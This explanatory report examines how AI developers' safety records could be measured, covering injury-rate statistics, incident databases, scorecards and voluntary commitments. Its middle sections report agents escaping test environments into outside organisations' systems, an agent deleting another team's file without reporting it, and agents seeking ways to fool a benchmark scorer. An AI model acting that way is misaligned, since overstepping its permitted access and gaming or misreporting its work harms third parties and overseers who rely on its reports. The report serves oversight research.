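Construction clients often screen contractors by their total recordable incident rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about that many hours in a year, so a rate of 1 means roughly one injury or illness per 100 full-time workers a year.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the rate deserves this trust, using 15 years of monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. The paper puts the total at 3.26 trillion hours, which is probably a misprint, because it would take about 109 million people working full-time for all 15 years. A total of 3.26 billion hours would take about 109,000, which is more plausible.

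The researchers fitted a model to each company's past rates and checked how well it predicted later ones. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, which is what the researchers mean when they conclude that the rate is 96 to 98 percent random. A company needed at least 100 months of data, more than eight years, before its past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well.

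That doesn't mean the ten companies were equally safe. A firm's monthly counts would jump around even if it were twice as dangerous as its neighbour. Members of the industry alliance that supplied the data also paid for the study, and contractors may prefer not to be judged on injury rates, but the main statistical point doesn't depend on their data. Hallowell and colleagues compare a firm that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, with a larger one that had 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The larger firm looks nearly twice as safe, but the 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19, overlap heavily. If the two firms were equally safe, the smaller one would still have 7 or more of the 31 injuries about 13 percent of the time.

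A company needs about 300 million hours of work to measure a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05. That is 150,000 people working full time for a year.

### Two AI developers, one twice as safe

Serious AI incidents are much rarer than cut fingers, so the problem is worse. Suppose developer A truly has two serious incidents a year on average and developer B has four. Suppose also that the incidents follow a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The chance of exactly *k* incidents in a year is then

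P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where λ is the average, 2 for A and 4 for B. To find how often A records at least as many incidents as B, take each possible count for A and multiply its probability by the chance that B has that many or fewer.

| A's incidents | Chance of this count | Chance that B has no more | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
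| 3 | 18.0% | 43.3% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 62.9% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 78.5% | 2.8% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 89% or higher | 1.5% |

The products add up to about 27 percent, so in more than a quarter of years the developer that is twice as safe ties with the other or looks worse.

Waiting helps, but slowly. Suppose a government waits until the two developers have had *n* incidents between them. If they were equally safe, B would account for half of the incidents on average, whereas its true share is two-thirds (4 out of 6). The government wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when there is no difference, and detects this difference 80 percent of the time. It needs

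n = [(1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)) ÷ (⅔ − ½)]²

which is (1.376 ÷ 0.167)², or about 68 incidents. At six a year, that takes some eleven years. Both developers would have replaced their models many times by then, and the early incidents would say little about how either company works now.

Counts can show a much bigger gap. If B had 20 incidents a year and A had 2, about nine incidents would be enough to show the difference, and they would occur within five months. Counts are therefore better for identifying a reckless company than for ranking several fairly careful ones.

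All of this assumes that the government learns of every incident. Now let A detect and disclose 80 percent of its incidents and B only 30 percent:

A: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 disclosed incidents a year

B: 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 disclosed incidents a year

A, the safer developer, now looks worse on average. In any one year, it has a 47 percent chance of disclosing more incidents than B and a 29 percent chance of disclosing fewer. B has twice as many incidents, so A looks worse on average whenever it discloses more than twice the share that B does. Extra years of data reduce the effect of luck but don't correct this bias, so the government would slowly become more confident in the wrong ranking.

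Construction has this problem too. BCSP Shift's *Does OSHA's Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* cites an evaluation of employers' injury logs that suggested up to 66 percent of injury reporting could be wrong.

### Do small harms predict large ones?

Serious accidents are rare, so one option is to count minor ones, which are far more common. This works only if both have the same causes. Safety managers long assumed that they do, and that each death corresponds to a fixed number of minor injuries. The estimate of lives saved by Acea's audits relies on a similar assumption.

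Hallowell and colleagues found no association between the injury rate and deaths in their data. But deaths are so rare that the ten companies may have had too few to reveal a modest link, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Still, given this finding, anyone who wants to use small harms as a stand-in for large ones should have to show that the two are linked.

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig is the best-known warning against judging safety by injury counts. The rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. On April 20, 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board, partly to congratulate the crew. That evening the well blew out and 11 people died. Transocean later cited its injury figures to call 2010 the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", and paid its executives safety bonuses. After an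 outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

The injury figures may well have been accurate. They measured whether people slipped on stairs or hurt their hands, and a crew can get very good at preventing such injuries without getting better at controlling pressure in a well. Hours before the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well wasn't sealed, a mistake that an injury log would not record.

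By 2002, acid had eaten through most of the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. The regulator's indicators there were more closely related to the real danger, but they still didn't reveal it. One tracked leaks of reactor coolant, the source of the acid. Unexplained leakage had risen but was well below the legal limit, so the plant kept its good rating. GAO found in 2004 that the regulator had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner a good performer.

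AI developers have many small failures that would be easy to count, such as wrong answers, rude replies and filters that users get round. A developer could halve all of these without checking whether the computers it uses to test dangerous models are cut off from the internet.

### What AI incident databases collect

Several public databases list harms from AI. The AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor started with the non-profit Partnership on AI and opened to the public in 2020, lists more than a thousand incidents. Anyone can submit a news story or other public report. Editors decide whether it describes a harm or near-harm involving AI, group reports of the same event, and record who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories, so it covers more events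 with less checking.

Both depend mainly on the press, which makes them useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong but a poor basis for scoring a company. Journalists write more about a famous chatbot than about an obscure one with the same fault. A fraud victim seldom knows which model generated the fake voice on the phone, so the entry may not name a developer. When an app built on someone else's model gives dangerous advice, an editor has to decide how to divide the blame between the app and the model. A rise in entries can mean more harm, more use of AI or more reporters on the subject.

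The largest gap is whatever happens inside the developers themselves. The public learned in 2026 how much that can include.

### The agent incidents of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were working as agents, which can take actions on computers by themselves. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner meant that they did, and they got into the systems of three outside organisations.

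Anthropic found the three incidents within a day of starting its search, though the earliest dated from April. It reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything, so the incidents might never have been discovered without the search.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August, in test runs it had overlooked, while collecting records for METR, the non-profit evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as severe. A press-based database could not have listed the January incident until at least seven months after it happened.

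OpenAI's count also kept growing. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company's public disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had occurred in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The company had missed at least one chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that staff on duty decided the test could continue.

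California sued OpenAI in November. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state alleges that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, then refused to give full details. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the suit claims OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents. If those figures are right, the public knew of at most 35 percent of the incidents, close to the 30 percent for the hypothetical developer B. But these are one side's allegations, and the two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident.

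Ranking the two companies by these numbers would mean comparing 4 with 19, 28 or 80, depending on the date and the source. Anthropic's 4 would be 7 if runs were counted instead of incidents, because one incident consisted of four separate runs against the same target. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own test of an Anthropic model and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took unauthorised actions there as well. A scorer would have to decide whether to count that case against Anthropic, the institute or both.

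The descriptions of incidents also changed. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that assessment and now thinks the models were reckless and explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. An official who had classified the incidents by cause in July would have had to reclassify them in the autumn, and only because Anthropic kept investigating and published a less favourable explanation.

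### Was disclosure punished?

Disclosure caused trouble for both companies, especially OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August that it may have broken the law and ordered it to keep its records. A Democratic senator wrote to both companies to ask about their security.

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent both companies requests for information in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).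 The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission may have no case, because the act exempts research and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers a test that goes wrong.

These authorities' complaints concern the break-ins, not disclosure itself. California also alleges that OpenAI held information back. OpenAI denies this. It told CNBC that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that California had singled it out for a problem every major lab has found. If California's allegations are true, its suit punishes partial disclosure and gives companies a reason to tell regulators everything.

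But whatever the legal theory, a company deciding whether to disclose an incident will consider the cost. Suppose disclosure would cost it $20 million in legal fees and lost business. If the company conceals the incident, it has a 10 percent chance of being found out, which would cost it $100 million. Concealment then has an expected cost of $10 million, half the cost of disclosure. To make disclosure the less expensive choice, a government could bring its cost below $10 million, raise the cost of a failed cover-up above $200 million, or find hidden incidents more than 20 percent of the time. Laws that require developers to report some incidents mainly affect the cost of a failed cover-up and the chance of discovery.

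The calculation leaves out a company that never looks for incidents. Such a company may have the cleanest record in the industry without concealing anything or breaking a promise to disclose what it knows.

### Counting use and near misses

Dividing incidents by use would correct for a developer's size, much as the proposed score for defence contractors would have adjusted for their number of transactions. The average number of incidents is

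λ = r × E

where *r* is the rate per unit of use and *E* is the amount of use, or exposure. Regulators compare airlines by accidents per flight for this reason.

The difficulty is choosing *E*. Anthropic's first search found 3 incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 21 per million. Its wider search found 4 in 481 million records, or about 0.008 per million. The models had behaved no better, but the second rate is about 2,500 times lower because most of the added records came from activities where a break-in was much less likely. A fair denominator would include only comparable activity, such as hours of hacking tests with the usual safeguards off. An outsider would have to check it, because a developer could lower its rate by adding harmless work. Even with a fair denominator, a small count is still just as subject to luck.

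Counting near misses can shorten that wait. If A and B each had 50 near misses for every serious incident, they would have 300 a year between them, and the 68 events needed to tell them apart would occur in about 12 weeks instead of eleven years. But the near misses have to be events that could have led to the serious incident. If that incident is a break-in, an agent's blocked attempt to leave its test environment counts as a near miss, but getting a date wrong doesn't.

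Near-miss counts depend even more on companies' honesty than accident counts do, because a near miss usually has no victim to complain. OpenAI's alert on June 27 would have been a near miss if staff had stopped the test, and only OpenAI would have known. A company with good monitoring and staff who speak up will report more near misses, so a government that rewarded low counts would be rewarding companies for not reporting.

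Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, propose a way to measure safety without counting accidents. Inspectors look for hazards powerful enough to kill, such as a suspended load or a live cable, and record how often an effective safeguard is in place. The equivalent for AI would be to pick test environments at random and check whether each is really cut off from the internet. Anthropic's testing partner would have failed that check months before anyone read the records.

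### How aviation gets people to report

Aviation has the best-known answer to the fear of reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots.

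The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, took over handling the reports. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for hazards and send out warnings. They have received about two million reports.

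If a pilot reports a violation within ten days and the FAA learns of it some other way, the agency can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or a pilot with another violation in the past five years. Similarly, an airline can avoid a civil penalty if it reports its own unintentional violation to the FAA before the agency finds out, stops it at once and fixes the cause.

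AI developers could use both parts. A body with no power to fine developers or award them contracts could collect their reports of near misses and warn the others. If such a body had existed in January 2026, and Anthropic had noticed its first incident at the time, OpenAI could have checked its own test environments six months before the Hugging Face break-in. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report may be easy to trace even with the name removed.

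But NASA's scheme is a poor model for scoring developers. NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common it is, because reporting is voluntary and some people report more than others. A government that ranked developers by their confidential reports would also remove the reason for filing them.

The airlines' arrangement is closer to what a safety record needs, because the benefit depends on how the company handled the violation. A record could give a developer credit for finding an incident itself, telling the victims quickly and repairing the cause, and give no credit if someone else found the incident first. Much of this can be checked from dates. Anthropic acted fast after identifying its first three incidents on July 24, notifying the organisations on July 27 and publishing on July 30. But it was slow to notice incidents, taking about three months for the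 earliest of those three and about seven for the one from January. OpenAI took two or three months to notice three of the June incidents it added in October.

These intervals provide some evidence about a company's monitoring even when there are only three or four incidents. But they give a developer no advantage for searching its old records unless the search itself earns credit. The record would therefore have to include how many test runs each developer reviewed, how it chose them, and whether an outsider who repeated part of the search found the same incidents.

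## How are AI developers' safety records scored today?

The best-known scorecard of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Its July 2026 edition graded nine companies and gave none of them better than a C+. Three other scorecards are narrower. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the text of developers' safety frameworks. A team led from Stanford counts what developers disclose. Gray Swan, a security company, tests how their models behave. All four scorecards place Anthropic and OpenAI above xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but they differ on which company comes first. It is often unclear whether a company with a high score is safer or just more open.

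### How the institute makes a grade

The institute judges each company on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator in the risk assessment domain is whether the company runs human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Staff gathered system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports published up to June 3, 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and payments to outside testers.

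Seven outside reviewers, most of them professors, then read the evidence and gave letter grades only in the domains they knew. The institute supplied a grading scale but set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could give the most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0.

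| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
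| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found even the leading developers' plans inadequate.

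A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. The institute lists OpenAI's score as a C in its tables but as a C+ in its text. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, raising one reviewer's grade in one domain from C to C+ would have added 0.3 ÷ 7 ÷ 6, or about 0.007 points, to OpenAI's score. Three such changes out of 42 grades would have raised OpenAI to a C+.

The index also shows OpenAI falling from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition. The institute had added two indicators and a reviewer since then, and those changes could easily account for such a small drop. A government that paid a bonus for a C+ would be rewarding differences this small.

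### Candour and safety

The five companies that answered the survey are the five highest-ranked. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126, although Z.ai made the top five by only 0.01 points.

One possible reason is that careful companies have more to report and more staff to report it. Another is that answering the survey raises the score, because the institute counts participation as one of its ten information-sharing indicators. If all ten counted equally, full credit for answering would add at most 4.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points, to the overall score. That could explain Z.ai's lead over Alibaba, but not Meta's lead of 0.45.

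The indirect effect could be larger, since reviewers can give credit only for what they can see. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta could still earn some credit through their survey answers or related documents. xAI had answered the survey in earlier editions but did not this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of minors. The published scores do not show how much of the fall came from not answering the survey.

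The institute acknowledges it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A federal project manager, by contrast, at least knows whether the software was delivered.

A lack of information can also help a company. When the reviewers graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

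### How far can the index be trusted?

Outsiders cannot measure the index's reliability because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A company gets a 2.0 in a domain whether two reviewers both give it a C or one gives it a B and the other a D. In the second case, the score depends heavily on who was on the panel.

Suppose that five reviewers grade each domain and that their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. If all their errors are independent, the standard error is about 0.13 (0.7 ÷ √30) for a company's overall score and about 0.18 for the gap between two companies. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would then be just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level, but OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google would be too small. The true spread of grades may be smaller or larger. The institute could settle the question by publishing the grades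 without the reviewers' names, which would still give reviewers some protection from pressure.

The index separates companies much better than CPARS does. Its nine overall letter grades carry about 2.2 bits of information each, compared with 1.5 in the earlier example of contractor grades. Only a third of the companies share the most common grade. But a government buying the most capable models may have only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to choose from, and all three have a C+ in risk assessment.

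The ranking's validity is harder to judge. Evidence collection ended on June 3, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The two top-ranked companies have since reported incidents, some of which happened before the cutoff. The ranking may still be right, since lower-ranked companies may have missed incidents of their own, but reviewers working from public evidence can't see every serious failure. They did notice a related weakness at OpenAI, which had let staff use a model widely before outside testing was complete.

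The institute could eventually check whether companies with higher scores go on to behave better. With nine companies, the correlation between their ranking by score and their ranking by later behavior would have to be about 0.7 or higher to be distinguishable from chance. Until someone does this check, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly advises that the index is more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking its products.

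Companies can also gain points easily on the current index. Half of the information-sharing indicators concern signing voluntary commitments, filing voluntary reports or answering the survey. Z.ai and Alibaba have no published safety framework, yet they got a D- for frameworks, partly for signing pledges and having safety teams. The Future of Life Institute lists steps on its website that companies can take to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of these steps, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, could do good. But if contracts depended on the grade, companies would probably start with the steps that took the least effort per point.

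### Should an advocacy group keep the score?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. One of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another concerns its lobbying on safety laws. A careful developer could therefore lose points for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

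The institute takes several steps to limit bias. It applies the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company and leaves the grading to outside reviewers chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Reviewers grade against a fixed standard instead of ranking companies against each other. They also get an explanation of Chinese regulation, so that they don't penalise Chinese companies for working under a different system.

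But the institute still chooses the indicators and the reviewers. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. If a government used these grades to award contracts, a losing bidder could easily object that a campaigner for regulation had helped set them. People with strong views can grade fairly, though, and having no financial stake in the developers is an advantage.

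The new indicator on military use would be especially awkward for the Pentagon, because some reviewers criticised Anthropic for doing military work and the Pentagon excluded the company for restricting that work.

### Scoring policies, disclosures and behaviour

SaferAI avoids some of these problems by assessing a single type of document. In a SaferAI study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it and 100 percent if the treatment is exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

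In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic led with 35 percent. Because the criteria and weights are fixed, a second rater can score the same document and compare results item by item. However, the ratings score what a company promises in its framework, so a company can earn a good rating for a procedure that it later ignores. The ratings also become outdated quickly. Since July 2025, several leading companies have rewritten their frameworks and weakened pledges to pause, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

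*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by a Stanford-led team (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies' disclosure on 100 indicators, which cover subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and environmental impact. IBM came first with 95 points, although it is not a frontier developer. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

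Companies that cooperate also tend to get higher transparency scores. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the seven companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the researchers had to write averaged 25. Anthropic was an exception. It submitted no report but scored 46 points, more than Google and OpenAI, which both submitted one.

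Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also made several indicators harder to meet. This keeps the index relevant, but a company whose score fell may be disclosing as much as before. A safety record meant to show change over several years would need to keep some indicators fixed.

Gray Swan measures models directly. In December 2026, it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a cheating test. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

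OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, though the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent. Google's models ranged from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8 percent, the worst result of all, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Google's standing depends on which model is counted.

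Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train their models on the answers. Developers also don't supply the data. But Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

A model's low cheating rate is also limited evidence about its developer. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during the Hugging Face incident in July while looking for ways to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer. OpenAI may have trained this tendency out of the models it released in November, but a low cheating rate in those models would still be little evidence of how well the company secures its own tests.

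### Do the rankings agree?

The table gives each developer's rank among those listed, with its score in brackets. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the last column uses each company's model that cheated least. Dashes mark missing scores.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | Gray Swan, cheating rate, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
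| Anthropic | 1 (2.66) | 1 (35%) | 1 (46) | 2 (4.1%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.28) | 2 (33%) | 3 (35) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Google | 3 (2.01) | 4 (20%) | 2 (41) | 3 (8.0%) |
| Meta | 4 (1.32) | 3 (22%) | 5 (31) | – |
| Z.ai | 5 (0.88) | – | – | 4 (16.6–44.1%) |
| Alibaba | 6 (0.87) | – | 6 (26) | – |
| xAI | 7 (0.65) | 5 (18%) | 8 (14) | 5 (50.9%) |
| DeepSeek | 8 (0.47) | – | 4 (32) | – |
| Mistral | 9 (0.33) | – | 7 (18) | – |

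Z.ai's entry is a range because Faisal gives only the lowest and highest rates for four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Z.ai's model among the poor performers in that group.

The rankings agree fairly well. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The institute's index has a rank correlation of 0.79 with the transparency index for the eight companies in both, and 0.9 with SaferAI's ratings for five companies.

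The SaferAI figure is weaker confirmation than it looks because the two scores partly share a source. For its safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI provided. The transparency index and the institute's index both reward disclosure, so they would agree to some extent even if disclosure had nothing to do with safety.

Gray Swan's result is the most independent check, since it doesn't depend on what companies publish. Its correlation with the institute's index is also 0.9 for five companies, but it drops to 0.6 if Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google. The order also changes with the behaviour tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

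A government could therefore have some confidence in placing Anthropic and OpenAI well above xAI. It would have much less basis for rewarding first place, because OpenAI ranks first, second or third depending on the scorecard.

### Why do raters disagree?

Investors have had the same problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six rating agencies and found that the correlation between two agencies' scores averaged only 0.54. Differences in how agencies measured the same subject accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement, differences in which subjects they included for 38 percent, and differences in how much each subject counted for only 6 percent.

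There are too few AI developers and scorecards to repeat that calculation, but all three causes are visible. Scope probably explains why DeepSeek ranks fourth of the eight companies in the transparency index but near the bottom in the institute's index. The transparency index gives credit for explaining how a company built its model. DeepSeek ranks low in the institute's index because it has no safety framework or public whistleblowing policy.

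Two raters can score the same framework differently even when they use the same indicators. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 35 percent in 2025. The institute's reviewers gave it a B- in 2026, which is worth 2.7 of 4.3 points, or 63 percent. OpenAI's framework received 33 percent from SaferAI and a C+, or 53 percent, from the institute. Some of the difference may be real improvement, since both companies had updated their frameworks, and a given percentage doesn't mean the same thing on both scales. But if a government rewarded every framework that earned at least half the available points, two companies would qualify under the institute's grades and none under SaferAI's.

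Almost any choice of domain weights would leave the leaders in the same order, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google's. The order could change if risk assessment counted for almost everything, because OpenAI narrowly leads there. Weights matter more lower down. xAI scores higher than Alibaba on risk assessment and frameworks but lower on current harms and governance, so tripling the weights of risk assessment and frameworks would probably put xAI ahead.

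Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that rated a company highly on one subject tended to rate it highly on others. The same effect could help Anthropic, which leads or ties in every column of letter grades. Anthropic may deserve all of those grades, or reviewers impressed by its openness may have graded it generously in other domains. If the institute published each reviewer's grades, others could check whether those who graded Anthropic generously in one domain also did so in the rest.

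## Do AI developers keep their safety commitments, and can outsiders tell?

A federal rater judges a contractor against a contract that states what the firm must deliver and when. AI developers have no such contract with the public about safety, but they have made many promises, and a promise with a date and a test is close to a contract. Outsiders can usually tell whether a company published a document it had promised, but rarely whether it did what the document describes. Companies also sometimes change a promise before anyone can hold them to it.

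### The White House promises of 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report capabilities and risks publicly, and to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

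The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

A score of zero may mean that a company broke a promise, or that it kept the promise and published no evidence, so these scores don't mean that the companies broke 47 percent of their promises. The companies promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting.

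The commitment to protect model weights was the hardest to check, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. If 11 companies scored zero and the other five met at most two of the three indicators, the average can't be above 21 percent. Private exchanges with the government were also hard to check. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for these, because they had public agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

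Other promises, such as "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children", were too vague to test, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions before discussing the rest. If they had awarded points at random, at the same average rate, they would have agreed about half the time, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

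Some companies also earned points for promises that didn't apply to them. The commitment on labelling AI-made audio and images had the highest average score, 92 percent, partly because companies without audio or image models got full credit. Suppose one of those companies has 16 of the 30 points, including four for this commitment. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 53 to 46 percent (12 of 26).

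### The Seoul promises of 2024

The promises companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check because they included a deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework and details of its risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined by February 2025.

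Of the 20 companies that signed, 12 published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. So 60 percent clearly kept this part of the promise, although Anthropic had already done so by publishing its framework in 2023.

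Missing the deadline seems to have had little effect on the other companies. METR's online list showed the same six without a framework in March 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, still had none in June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Mistral's reply that the institute's index penalises companies that release their models' weights and so let customers add safety controls themselves. That may justify a different kind of framework, but it doesn't explain why Mistral agreed to publish one and then didn't.

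Like Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no framework, but METR doesn't list them as signatories, so they broke no Seoul promise. A record that counted only broken promises would rank them above Mistral even though they have done no more.

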